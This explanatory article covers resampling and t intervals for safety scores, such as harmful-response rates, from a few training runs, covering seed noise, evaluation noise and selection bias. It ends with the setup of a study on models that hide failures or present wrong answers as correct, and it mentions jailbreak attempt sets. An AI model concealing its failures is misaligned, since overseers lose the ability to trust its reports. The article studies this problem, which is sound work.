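# Jackknife and bootstrap error bars for safety scores from a few training runs

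## Background: training runs, safety scores and confidence intervals

The jackknife and the bootstrap are resampling methods for putting an error bar on a number computed from a sample, such as a mean. The analyst recomputes the number on altered versions of the sample and uses how much it changes as a measure of uncertainty. Most of the theory behind these methods concerns large samples, but machine-learning researchers also use them on very small ones, in which each observation is the score of an entire trained neural network. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended bootstrap intervals to researchers who can do only 3 to 10 training runs per task.

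Safety testing raises the same problem. Suppose a developer trains a language model five times, changing only the random seed, and sends each copy the same harmful requests. In this invented example, the copies give harmful responses to 4, 5, 6, 7 and 18 percent of the requests. The developer wants to report the mean, 8 percent, with an error bar. How wide should the bar be, and what could a reader conclude from it?

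### Recipes, runs and seeds

The *recipe* is everything the developer fixes before training starts: the data, the starting checkpoint (the saved weights from which training begins), the code, the hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and the rule for when to stop. A *run* is one complete execution of the recipe, and it produces one trained model. K is the number of runs, here five. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) makes the same distinction for image classifiers. Its training configuration includes everything except the random seed, and executing it amounts to drawing one network from the distribution of networks that the configuration can produce.

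A seed is a whole number that starts a pseudorandom number generator, a routine whose output looks random but repeats exactly when started from the same seed. Training code uses the generator's numbers for many purposes. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) lists the main ones for ordinary supervised training: setting the initial weights, ordering the training examples, data augmentation (random alterations of the examples, such as cropping an image) and dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training. The paper also counts the choice of training data as a source of variation, but changing only the seed leaves that choice fixed.

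Language-model developers usually do their safety training on top of an existing checkpoint, so most of the starting weights are the same in every run, but runs can still differ by chance. In one experiment, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varied the seeds for shuffling the data, for initializing LoRA (a small set of extra weights trained in place of the full network) and for sampling responses during reinforcement learning. The sampling seed affects more than the order of the data. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, received a reward for each, and shifted toward the answers that scored above the group's average. A different seed can produce different answers and rewards, so the model can learn different things from the same prompts.

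Small differences of this kind can grow. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network to a chosen point, made a small change to a copy of it, and then trained both with identical random choices. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks to different solutions. This sensitivity fell quickly as training continued. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialized ones, but the stability varied considerably between tasks, so starting from the same checkpoint does not guarantee similar results.

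That sensitivity also explains why two runs with the same seed number can end differently. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of addition matters. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the software library many researchers use to train their networks, warns that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms. Even on one machine, the library may use a different algorithm for the same operation on a later execution, unless the user turns that feature off. Bouthillier and colleagues trained 200 times with every seed fixed to measure the numerical noise that remained. In *Identically Trained Language Models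 Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated a pretraining run from its own seed. The new models differed from the original in their weak spots nearly as much as models from a new seed did.

The unit of observation is therefore the run, not the seed number, as Agarwal and colleagues also note. *Seed noise* is the usual name for all chance differences between runs of one recipe, although hardware causes some of them.

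### How a model gets a safety score

The *run score* is the safety metric measured on the model from one run. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) report a real case with the same design as the invented one. They did five fine-tuning runs per setting, differing only in the seed, and sent each resulting model 440 unsafe instructions from a public benchmark, ten for each of 44 risk categories. A second language model, the judge, labelled every response as a refusal or as substantial help with the unsafe request. The run score was the percentage of requests that the model fulfilled.

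Every step adds noise. The score depends on which 440 prompts the benchmark's designers happened to write. The judge also makes mistakes. In the benchmark's original validation, its agreement with human annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Finally, a language model normally picks each word at random, favoring likelier words, and the developer controls how random the choice is through a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the model always picks the likeliest next word. Fraser and colleagues scored models at temperatures 0 and 0.7, and found that five evaluations of the same model at 0.7 could differ enough to change a researcher's interpretation.

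*Evaluation noise* is the variation in a run score that comes from the prompts, the sampled responses or the judge while the trained model stays fixed. It persists even at temperature 0. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports an average flip rate, a measure of how often refusal decisions change from one sampling to the next, of 19.4 percent at temperature 1.0 and 7.8 percent at temperature 0. Using only one response per prompt misclassified 7.6 percent of the prompts.

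Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, estimates the rough size of this noise by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection of possible questions. The variance of the test score then has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the sampled answers, and both shrink as the number of questions n grows. When every answer counts as 0 or 1 and the average score is p, the two together give a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A model with an 8 percent harmful-response rate on 440 independently drawn prompts would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. This error bar applies to one trained model and doesn't show what a second training run would produce. It is also far too small to explain how one copy in the example reached 18 percent while the other four stayed at 7 or below.

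### Populations, samples and the standard error

A *population* is the full set of values that an investigator wants to learn about, and a *sample* is the part actually observed. In the example, the sample is five run scores, and the population is all the scores that unlimited runs of the same recipe would give on the same test. The average of that population is the *seed mean*. Nobody can observe the seed mean, but the sample mean of 8 percent is an estimate of it.

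The *standard deviation* describes how far individual scores typically lie from their mean. For a sample x₁, …, x_K with mean x̄, the formula is

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (K − 1) ).

The five deviations from 8 are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 10. Their squares add up to 130, and 100 of that comes from the bad run. Dividing by 4 gives 32.5, and the square root is 5.70 percentage points.

The *standard error* is the estimated standard deviation of a summary, here the mean over K runs. Training five new models would give a different mean, and the standard error estimates how far such means typically fall from the seed mean. For independent runs, the standard error of the mean is s/√K, which here is 5.70/√5 = 2.55 points.

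People constantly confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, and printed error bars often don't make clear which one they show. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh recommend the standard deviation for showing how much a future training run will typically vary from the average. It does not shrink with more runs, because repeating a training recipe doesn't make its results less variable. The standard error does shrink, and would fall to 1.27 with twenty runs of the same spread. According to a conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state which of the two their error bars show, which factors of variability the bars capture, how they were calculated, and under what assumptions.

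Dividing by √K requires the run scores to be *independent*, meaning that once the recipe is known, learning one score gives no information about another. Separate runs with separate seeds come close to this by construction. People can choose seed numbers by habit (the three reinforcement-learning runs in *MLToolBench* (2026) used 42, 1337 and 2026) because the generator turns any seed into an unrelated stream of numbers. Choosing which seeds to report after seeing the scores, however, would matter a great deal. *MLToolBench* ruled this out by evaluating every final checkpoint and selecting none of them on test performance.

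*Exchangeability* is a weaker condition. Scores are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution, so the labels "run 1" and "run 5" carry no information. Independent draws from one population are always exchangeable, but exchangeable scores can be dependent. Suppose that each score is the sum of a random part common to all five runs and a random part specific to that run, and that both parts have variance v. These scores are exchangeable, but their mean has variance v + v/5 = 1.2v, while the usual formula s²/K captures only the run-specific part and averages v/5 = 0.2v. The reported standard error would be too small by a factor of about 2.4, and the five scores alone would not reveal this.

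A starting checkpoint shared by all five runs could be such a common part, depending on the claim. For the seed mean, the checkpoint is a fixed part of the recipe, so the runs are independent. But if the claim is about what would happen if the developer rebuilt the checkpoint too, the checkpoint is random, and the runs are dependent because they share it.

### What a confidence interval guarantees

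The 95 percent in a 95 percent confidence interval describes the procedure that produces the interval. Agarwal and colleagues define it as the share of intervals that would contain the true score if the whole experiment were rerun many times, with a new set of runs and a new interval each time. If the developer repeated the five-run experiment a thousand times, which would take five thousand training runs, the seed mean would stay the same but the interval would change each time. It would be wide when the five scores were spread out and narrow when they were close together. The share of intervals that contain the seed mean is the *coverage*. The percentage that the developer reports with the interval, usually 95, is the *nominal level*.

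An interval procedure is *valid* if its coverage is at or above the nominal level. If a nominal 95 percent interval contains the seed mean in only 80 percent of repetitions, it misses four times as often as it should (20 percent of the time instead of 5 percent). A good procedure must also give reasonably narrow intervals, because an interval from 0 to 100 percent has perfect coverage for any harmful-response rate but is useless.

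A reader can't tell any of this from a single printed interval, which either contains the seed mean or misses it. Confidence in the interval has to come from mathematics that covers the case, or from simulations where the investigator knows the true value. This is a practical concern for AI testing. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards institute NIST, that some ways of computing benchmark metrics give invalid uncertainty estimates or involve assumptions that nobody has noticed.

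### The t interval

The textbook interval for a mean of a few observations is the *t interval*:

x̄ ± t × s/√K,

where t is a quantile of Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. (The degrees of freedom are K − 1 because the deviations from the sample mean always add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others.) With hundreds of questions in a test, Miller can use 1.96 as the multiplier, the value for a normal distribution. With five runs that is too small, because s is itself a shaky estimate. A sample that happens to bunch together gives a small s and a short interval, and the mean may be well off target at the same moment. William Gosset met the problem at the Guinness brewery in Dublin, where, as the textbook chapter OpenStax's *A Single Population Mean Using the Student's t-Distribution* recounts, experiments with hops and barley produced very few samples and the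 usual method gave inaccurate intervals. His remedy was a distribution with heavier tails, which yields a larger multiplier.

The multiplier shrinks as K grows. In the table published by IUPAC, the international chemistry union, the 95 percent multiplier is 12.71 for two observations, 4.30 for three, 2.78 for five, 2.26 for ten and 2.06 for twenty-five. For the five runs in the example, the half-width is 2.776 × 2.55 = 7.08, so the 95 percent t interval runs from 0.9 to 15.1 percent. Using 1.96 instead would give an interval from 3.0 to 13.0 percent, which is about 30 percent shorter.

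The worst run, at 18 percent, lies outside the interval. This is not a contradiction, because the interval is for the average score over all possible runs, not the score of the next model trained.

The t interval has exactly 95 percent coverage when the run scores are independent draws from one normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Four scores between 4 and 7 and a fifth at 18 do not look much like draws from a bell curve, but five scores are too few to tell. A rate cannot fall below zero, so a rate near zero can rise further than it can fall, which is one reason to expect a lopsided population.

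### The idea of resampling

Resampling seems to avoid the need to assume a bell curve. The lecture notes *The Bootstrap* start from an ideal case, in which an investigator draws many fresh samples from the population and computes the mean of each. The scatter of those means would show the uncertainty directly, without a formula. Drawing that many samples is impractical, so the investigator treats the observed sample as a stand-in for the population and draws from it instead. The jackknife uses the same stand-in but only leaves out one observation at a time. According to the notes, the bootstrap requires the observations to be independent draws from one distribution, and the quality of the stand-in depends on how many observations there are. More computing time can produce more resamples but not more observations. With five runs, the stand-in population consists of the values 4, 5, 6, 7 and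 18 percent, each with probability one fifth, so a resample can never include a run worse than 18 percent.

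## Deciding what the error bar is about

An error bar describes how much a result would vary if somebody repeated the experiment, so it has no clear meaning until the developer decides what a repetition would change. With five fine-tuned copies of a model, the developer could retrain with new seeds, retest one copy on new prompts, or rebuild the starting checkpoint and begin again. The results would vary by a different amount in each case. Resampling the five run scores imitates only retraining with new seeds.

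### Four possible targets

| What the claim is about | What a repetition would redo | What the interval needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seed mean | All K runs, with new seeds | The K run scores |
| The score of the one released model | The test, on the same trained model | That model's own responses |
| The score of the next run | One further run | The K run scores, in a prediction interval |
| The mean over new data or new starting checkpoints | The data or checkpoint, then the runs | Runs from several datasets or checkpoints |

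Comparing training recipes means comparing their mean scores over seeds. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) trained variants of an image-recognition system with the same three seeds, subtracted the accuracies seed by seed and computed a t interval for the mean difference. One variant beat another by 0.1 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to 0.8, so either could be better, and the paper doesn't claim they are equally good. Many comparisons use only one run per recipe, which is worse. Published image generators routinely differ by 0.1 in FID, a standard image-quality score, but *The FID Lottery* (2026) estimates that seed noise puts an uncertainty of ±0.38 on one trained model's FID when that score is near 15.

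Someone who will use the released model has little reason to care about the seed mean. Suppose the test had 440 independently drawn prompts and the developer releases the copy that scored 4 percent. Miller's formula gives a standard error of 0.9 points and an interval from about 2.2 to 5.8 percent. For the copy that scored 18 percent, the interval would run from 14.4 to 21.6 percent. In either case, the other four runs don't enter the calculation, because users will never use those models. The t interval for the seed mean, 0.9 to 15.1 percent, is wider than it needs to be for the copy that scored 4 percent and doesn't include the other copy's score of 18 percent.

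A developer who retrains every month with the same recipe cares about the next run, as does an outside laboratory trying to reproduce the result. A claim about the next run needs a prediction interval, which stays wide however many runs the developer does because individual runs still vary just as much. The later section on choosing an interval gives the formula.

Readers often assume the broadest claim without noticing. If a developer writes that a safety-training method leaves 8 percent harmful responses, people will expect something similar when they apply the method to another base model or collect their own training examples. Five runs that differ only in their seeds contain no information about that. The test prompts are also common to all five runs, and a claim about new prompts needs an interval that allows for them. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a paper on deepfake detection,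 has an interval of this kind. Its squared standard error is

V + s²/3,

where V is the variance from 2,000 bootstrap resamples of the people in the test set and s² is the variance among three training seeds. The researchers used a t multiplier with 2 degrees of freedom, which is the right number for the seed part alone. It makes the interval wider than necessary when most of the uncertainty comes from the people. Even this interval doesn't extend to new training data.

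### Why separate runs are independent

For the seed mean, there is a short argument that resampling runs is legitimate. Let ωᵢ stand for everything random in run i, which includes the numbers that the seed generates and any rounding differences in the hardware. The run score is then

Xᵢ = f(ωᵢ),

where f is the entire process of training a model, testing it and computing its score. The argument has two premises:

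1. The function f is the same for every run.
2. The inputs ω₁, …, ω_K are independent draws from one distribution.

The run scores are therefore independent and identically distributed. Learning ω₁ gives no information about ω₂, so f(ω₁) gives no information about f(ω₂). The scores also share a distribution, because each is the same function f applied to a draw from the same distribution.

Runs are the right thing to resample, even if the developer doesn't understand f or how neural networks learn. The scores are independent even if training is as sensitive to small changes as Kwok and colleagues found. Their variance is also finite, as the usual large-sample theory requires, because harmful-response rates lie between 0 and 100 percent. Neither fact establishes the shape of the population or how well five values represent it, so five runs may not be enough.

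The first premise holds when the recipe and the test stay the same. It fails if the developer fixes a bug after the third run, or if the company hosting the judge model replaces it with a newer version halfway through the evaluations.

When people pick seed numbers by habit, the second premise depends on the quality of the random number generator. A developer can avoid this dependence by drawing the seed numbers at random. The scores are then independent even if the generator is mediocre, and the seed mean is the average score over all the seed numbers the developer could have drawn.

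Hardware can belong to either f or ω. *Mind the Band* (2026) reports image-quality scores of 26.69, 26.80 and 26.72 decibels, a span of 0.12, for a model trained once on each of three machines with the same seed, code and data. Changing the seed in another group of models moved scores by at most 0.11. If all five runs use one machine, the machine belongs to f, and the seed mean is the mean for that machine. If the developer assigns a machine to each run at random, the machine belongs to ω.

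Runs can also share part of their random input. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) computes its main intervals by resampling 360 or 540 pairs of training runs as separate units, although some runs shared hyperparameter or trial seeds. The paper acknowledges that its main bootstrap doesn't model this dependence. Pairs with shared seeds can contain much less information than the same number of independent pairs, so the interval can be too narrow.

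### Missing runs

Independence also depends on which runs the developer reports. The developer should fix the seeds and the number of runs before seeing any scores. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to train a sixth model because the mean of five looks bad, and to stop adding runs when the mean looks better.

Dropping an unwelcome run does more damage. If the developer decides that the 18 percent run "must have gone wrong" and removes it, the remaining scores of 4, 5, 6 and 7 have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.29. Their t interval runs from 3.4 to 7.6 percent, compared with 0.9 to 15.1 for all five, and it no longer contains the original mean of 8. The new interval looks far more precise because the developer removed the run that accounted for most of the variability.

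Some runs do fail, though, and no developer would release a model whose training diverged. A rule for discarding such runs is legitimate if the developer writes it down in advance and applies it to each run separately. The remaining scores are still independent draws, but their mean estimates the average over only the runs that pass the rule, so readers also need to know how many runs failed.

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, show how much a failed run can matter and also how to report one. They compared two ways of choosing mathematical training problems on five base models. When they updated all the weights, one model did not converge. They left it out of the average, which was an 11.1-point advantage for one method, but printed its result of 0.5 points alongside. With the failed model, the average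 would be 9.0. (Their units here are five different base models, not five seeds, but the arithmetic is the same.)

A job that resumes from saved weights shares its early training with the job that crashed, so the two are not independent. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) therefore does not count failed or restarted jobs as independent runs.

### Choosing the best run or the best recipe

Many developers train several copies of a model and keep the best. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, accept this as a sound reason to report something other than the mean, but they object that a best score is hard to interpret without the number of runs. If run scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.163 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of ten is 1.539 better. A laboratory with more computers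 would therefore publish a better score for the same recipe. They looked at more than ten papers on one reading-comprehension benchmark, and most reported only the best model, without the number trained.

The advantage shrinks if the developer chooses the model on one set of prompts and reports its score on another. For normal scores, Bajgar and colleagues derive the expected score of the chosen model. With harmful responses, where lower is better, their formula becomes

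μ − ρ × σ × bₙ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the reporting set, ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores across runs, and bₙ is the constant for n runs, such as 1.163 for five. With a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 5.70, the best of five would average 1.4 percent if ρ were 1, and 4.7 percent if ρ were 0.5. If ρ were 0, choosing would achieve nothing. In some of their experiments the correlation was almost zero.

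A developer who releases the copy that scored 4 percent because of that score should test it again on prompts that weren't used to choose it, since part of its low score may be luck with the original prompts. An interval computed from the copy's responses in the new test is fine, no matter how many copies the developer chose from.

An interval can also cover the whole procedure of training many copies and keeping the best, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind computed one in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each type of probe with 100 seeds, kept the seed with the lowest error on validation data, and reported its error on separate test data. The chosen seed's test error was lower than the median seed's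 by an average of 0.008 across probe types, although the median reduction was only 0.003. For one of the ten types, the chosen seed was slightly worse than the median seed.

The ordinary bootstrap works badly here because most resamples give exactly the same answer. A resample of 100 seeds, drawn with replacement, contains the seed with the best validation error about 63 percent of the time, and that seed is selected whenever it is present. Kramár and colleagues instead fitted a smooth distribution to the pairs of validation and test errors, drew 100 artificial seeds from it, picked the one with the best validation error, and repeated this 20,000 times. They removed failed training runs before fitting the distribution. This matters little when the aim is to find the best seed, because a failed run would almost never be selected, but it would bias an estimate of the seed mean.

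Their main chart also shows Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they used as a classifier. They evaluated it once, at temperature 0. As the paper explains, its error bar shows only how precisely a limited number of test examples measures one fixed model, while the probes' bars show how the result would change with another 100 seeds. Checking whether the bars overlap therefore compares two different kinds of uncertainty. Some of the probes' bars are also lopsided, because the chosen probe did worse on the test than a typical winner would. Those bars describe the selection procedure and are not intervals for the true error of the probe that Google would deploy.

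Choosing a recipe by its scores causes the same bias as choosing a run. Suppose a developer tries ten learning rates with five runs each, and all ten recipes are equally safe. If each group's mean is normal with a standard error of 2.55 points, the lowest of the ten means will be 1.539 × 2.55 = 3.9 points too low on average. An interval centered on that mean will be too low by the same amount, even though the developer dropped no runs. Training the chosen recipe again with new seeds and reporting only the new scores removes this bias.

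Alternatively, the developer can make tuning part of the recipe and repeat it in every run. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) trained each variant with three seeds and reselected the settings of its editing methods for each seed, because a rerun of the full pipeline would also reselect them. In three of the four least stable results, most of the spread came from selecting different settings, not from the models.

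### Five fine-tunings from one checkpoint

Pretraining a language model costs far more than fine-tuning it, so a developer doing five safety-training runs will normally start them all from one pretrained checkpoint. If the claim is about the mean over all checkpoints, the run scores share the random effect of that checkpoint, as in the earlier example of exchangeable but dependent scores. Suppose the checkpoint and the seed each contribute a standard deviation of 4 points to a run's score.

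The spread among the five scores reflects only the seeds. For a mean, the jackknife standard error is the same as the usual one, here around 4/√5, or about 1.8 points. The true standard deviation of the error, measured from the mean over all checkpoints, is

√(4² + 4²/5) = 4.4 points.

That is 2.45 times the reported figure. The 95 percent t interval for five runs extends 2.776 standard errors in each direction, but it has the coverage of one that extends only 2.776/2.45 = 1.13. If both contributions are normal, the interval contains the mean over checkpoints about 68 percent of the time.

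More fine-tuning runs make the coverage worse:

| Design | Typical reported standard error | Actual error about the mean over checkpoints | Coverage of a 95 percent t interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 checkpoint, 5 fine-tunings | 1.8 | 4.4 | 68% |
| 1 checkpoint, 20 fine-tunings | 0.9 | 4.1 | 35% |
| 5 checkpoints, 1 fine-tuning each | 2.5 | 2.5 | 95% |

With twenty fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint, the interval shrinks around that checkpoint's mean, which is probably some distance from the mean over all checkpoints. With five checkpoints and one fine-tuning run for each, every score has its own checkpoint and seed contributions, so the scores are independent and the ordinary interval works.

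The equal split between checkpoint and seed is invented, and the real split will differ between recipes. But Chang and colleagues found that repeated pretraining runs produced models with different weaknesses, so there is no good reason to assume the checkpoint adds no variance. A developer with only one checkpoint can publish a correct interval by limiting the claim to fine-tunings *of this checkpoint*.

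### What published error bars describe

Several papers from 2026 state what their intervals leave out. Goudarzi and colleagues averaged each problem's results over three training seeds and then resampled the problems. They describe the resulting intervals as conditional on the trained checkpoints and report each seed's results separately, so readers can check how much that condition matters. For the model DeepSeek-Math, the reported advantage is 10.2 points, with an interval from 8.9 to 11.5. The three seeds gave 11.4, 10.4 and 8.8. A t interval for the seed mean, computed from these three numbers, runs from 6.9 to 13.5, which is two and a half times as wide. Both intervals exclude zero, so the conclusion holds, but with a smaller effect the wider interval might have included zero.

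In *Mind the Band*, for example, the intervals come from resampling test scenes, and the paper warns that gaps of about 0.1 decibels between single runs are within run-to-run variation even when those intervals exclude zero. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* used seed 42 for every training run, and cautions that a model retrained with another seed could score outside the reported intervals. The computing needed for repeated training is a common reason for not checking. In *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026), each fine-tuning run took 9.5 to 37.9 hours of computing on an H200 graphics processor, and the researchers did only one run for each model they report.

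Papers sometimes report variation across "seeds" when the model was trained only once. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) has a "six-seed" confidence interval in which the seeds select different sets of test problems for one trained model. In *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026), the "seed" standard deviation measures random variation in the answers of a fixed checkpoint. Both are reasonable to measure, but neither gives information about the seed mean as defined here.

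Safety researchers have similar habits. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to answer sensitive questions more helpfully without becoming less safe. They tested significance by splitting the test data into three equal parts and by resampling individual prompts. The three parts all measure the same trained model, even though a statistical formula can treat them as if they were three runs.

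System cards usually concern the released model, which is the right target for most of their readers, but they are less clear about where the error bars come from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent (± 0.73) of harmful single-message requests. The caption does not define the ±. Anthropic ran these evaluations on the final snapshot of the model, so the ± cannot include differences between training runs. The same table gives 96.34 percent (± 0.16) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. If both models had answered the same number of independent prompts, Miller's formula would make the newer model's bar about 1.2 times as wide, but the printed bar is 4.6 times as wide. Different numbers of responses or different methods could explain this, but the reader cannot tell which.

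OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) labels its brackets 95 percent confidence intervals for the share of jailbreak attempts that the model refused, but the accompanying text does not explain what OpenAI resampled. The prompts are a fixed set that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier OpenAI models. Even if the intervals account for the choice of prompts, they apply only to further prompts from the same attackers. They would not show how often jailbreak attempts by ordinary users would succeed, or how a retrained copy would score on the same attacks.

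## How much safety scores change when a model is retrained

Scores from five training runs differ because of evaluation noise as well as the seed, although a developer who resamples them treats the seed as the only cause. Noise that affects each score independently does no harm, because resampling counts it automatically. But resampling misses any error that all five scores share, however large, because a shared error doesn't change the differences between them.

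### The four parts of a run score

Suppose the developer sends the same n prompts to each of K trained models and collects R responses to each prompt. Let yᵢⱼᵣ be 1 if response r of run i to prompt j is harmful, and 0 otherwise. A standard statistical model splits this result into an overall rate and four deviations from it:

yᵢⱼᵣ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼᵣ

- μ is the rate of harmful responses over all possible runs and all prompts of this kind.
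- aᵢ is the *seed effect*. Run i may be more harmful than other runs across prompts in general.
- bⱼ is the *prompt effect*. Some prompts get harmful answers from nearly every run.
- cᵢⱼ is the *seed-by-prompt effect*. Run i may have a weak spot for prompt j that the other runs lack.
- eᵢⱼᵣ is *response noise*, which includes random word choice and inconsistent labelling by the judge.

If each deviation has its own variance V and they are all independent, the variance of the mean over K runs is

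V(seed)/K + V(seed × prompt)/(K × n) + V(response)/(K × n × R) + V(prompt)/n.

| Part | More runs | More prompts | More responses per prompt | Visible in the spread between runs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed effect | Shrinks | Same | Same | Yes |
| Seed-by-prompt effect | Shrinks | Shrinks | Same | Yes |
| Response noise | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks | Yes |
| Prompt effect | Same | Shrinks | Same | No |

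The variance between run scores, s², contains the first three parts, so s²/K estimates their contribution to the error of the mean. It doesn't include the prompt effect, because every run answers the same prompts. If the test contains unusually difficult prompts that add 3 points to every run, the scores in the example become 7, 8, 9, 10 and 21 percent. Their mean rises from 8 to 11, but their standard deviation is still 5.70, so the t, jackknife and bootstrap intervals move up by 3 points without getting wider.

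That is harmless for the seed mean on this particular test, but not for a claim about harmful requests in general.

### Testing each trained model again

Evaluating a model a second time costs far less than training another one, and it gives a direct measure of response noise. Suppose each run score is the average of R evaluations on the same prompts. Let s² be the variance of these averages between runs, and let w² be the average variance between evaluations of one model. Then

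s² − w²/R

estimates the variance that retraining causes on this set of prompts. If the answer is negative, the estimate is zero.

Suppose the developer evaluated each of the five models three times and the averages were 4, 5, 6, 7 and 18. Repeated evaluations of one model had a standard deviation of 1 point, so response noise adds 1/3 to the variance of the averages. That variance is 32.5, so the estimated variance from retraining is 32.5 − 1/3 = 32.2, nearly all of the total. If the averages had been 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, the estimate would be 0.5 − 1/3 = 0.17, and two thirds of the variance would be response noise.

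In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) applied this approach to 60 reinforcement-learning runs, 30 using a network with memory and 30 using one without. The agents had 32 moves to find and pick up a red ball on a small grid. Each agent played each of 64 test maps, which correspond to prompts, once and then three more times with newly sampled actions. Evaluation noise accounted for 16 percent of the variance in final success between runs with memory and 37 percent between runs without it.

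A yes/no summary of the same runs was much less reliable. A task counted as "acquired" once an agent succeeded at least 75 percent of the time at two checks in a row, and 26 of the 30 agents with memory met that standard. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved checkpoints, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30. Evaluation noise made up 76 percent of the variance in the verdict, and the interval for the seed's part of the variance included zero. An agent near the threshold can pass or fail by luck, and the verdict doesn't show that it was close. A safety rule such as "at most 5 percent harmful responses" has the same weakness. The model that scored 5 percent in the running example could easily fail a second evaluation.

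The maps were another large source of variation. For a single episode played by the network without memory, the estimated variances were 0.0032 for the seed, 0.0184 for seed-by-map, 0.1313 for noise and 0.0911 for the map. With 30 runs and 64 maps, the first three terms give the mean a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and adding the map term raises it to 4.0. Resampling the 30 run scores would give about 1.4, which is right for these 64 maps but nearly three times too small for maps in general. More maps would close that gap, but more training runs would not, as Reveron-Fonseca notes.

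Most response noise in language models comes from a minority of prompts. A prompt adds no noise if the model always refuses it, and adds the most if the model refuses it half the time. *The Instability of Safety* reports that, for one Llama model, 89 percent of the copyright-related prompts were unstable across sampling settings, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. The judge also adds noise. Of the 81 prompts whose labels changed for one Qwen model at temperature 0, at least 9 changed because of the judge alone.

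### Do lucky runs stay lucky?

Even without response noise, two runs can score differently without one model being better than the other, because each may fail on a different handful of borderline prompts (the seed-by-prompt effect). Jordan studied this in 2023 by training 60,000 image classifiers at each of four training lengths on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. At the longest training length, accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between runs, and the highest and lowest scores differed by 1.4 points.

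Jordan then split the test images into two halves. If some networks were really better, those that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best network on the first half did no better than average on the second.

To estimate how much the networks would differ on an unlimited supply of new images, Jordan derived the formula

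n/(n − 1) × ( variance of the run scores − (1/n²) × Σ vⱼ ),

where n is the number of test images and vⱼ is the variance between runs in whether they misclassify image j. The subtracted sum is the variance the run scores would have if each network's mistakes were independent of one another. What remains comes from networks that are better or worse across the board. The estimated standard deviation fell from 0.15 to 0.033 points, so about 95 percent of the variance in test scores said nothing about which network was better.

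The running example has 440 prompts, one response to each and an average harmful-response rate of 8 percent. By the same reasoning, the subtracted sum is at most 0.08 × 0.92/440, or about 1.7 squared percentage points. The variance between the five scores is 32.5, so independent mistakes on individual prompts can explain only about 5 percent of it, and the run that scored 18 percent really is a worse model.

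Jordan found two exceptions to the reassuring result, both closer to safety training than the main experiment. The first was fine-tuning. After 1,000 fine-tunings of the language model BERT-Large to recognize paraphrases, the standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 on new examples, so most of the variation was real. For the smaller BERT-Base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. The second exception was testing on data unlike the training data. Classifiers trained on ordinary photographs differed by an estimated 0.034 points on new photographs, but by 0.257 on sketches. Safety tests often combine the two conditions by sending unusual prompts to a fine-tuned model, but none of these experiments measured a safety score.

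### Twenty retrainings of one language model

The most detailed evidence about a safety-related behavior comes from *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* by Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Anthropic. They studied *failure disclosure*, the share of failed attempts in which a model acknowledges that it failed. A model that doesn't disclose a failure either stops without comment or presents a wrong answer as correct, which makes it harder to supervise.

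The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 1,000 examples, of which 135 ended with an honest report of failure. They then trained it with reinforcement learning for 300 steps, rewarding correct solutions but not honesty about failures. They repeated the reinforcement learning 20 times with different seeds and evaluated 480 responses from each model to the same 20 prompts.

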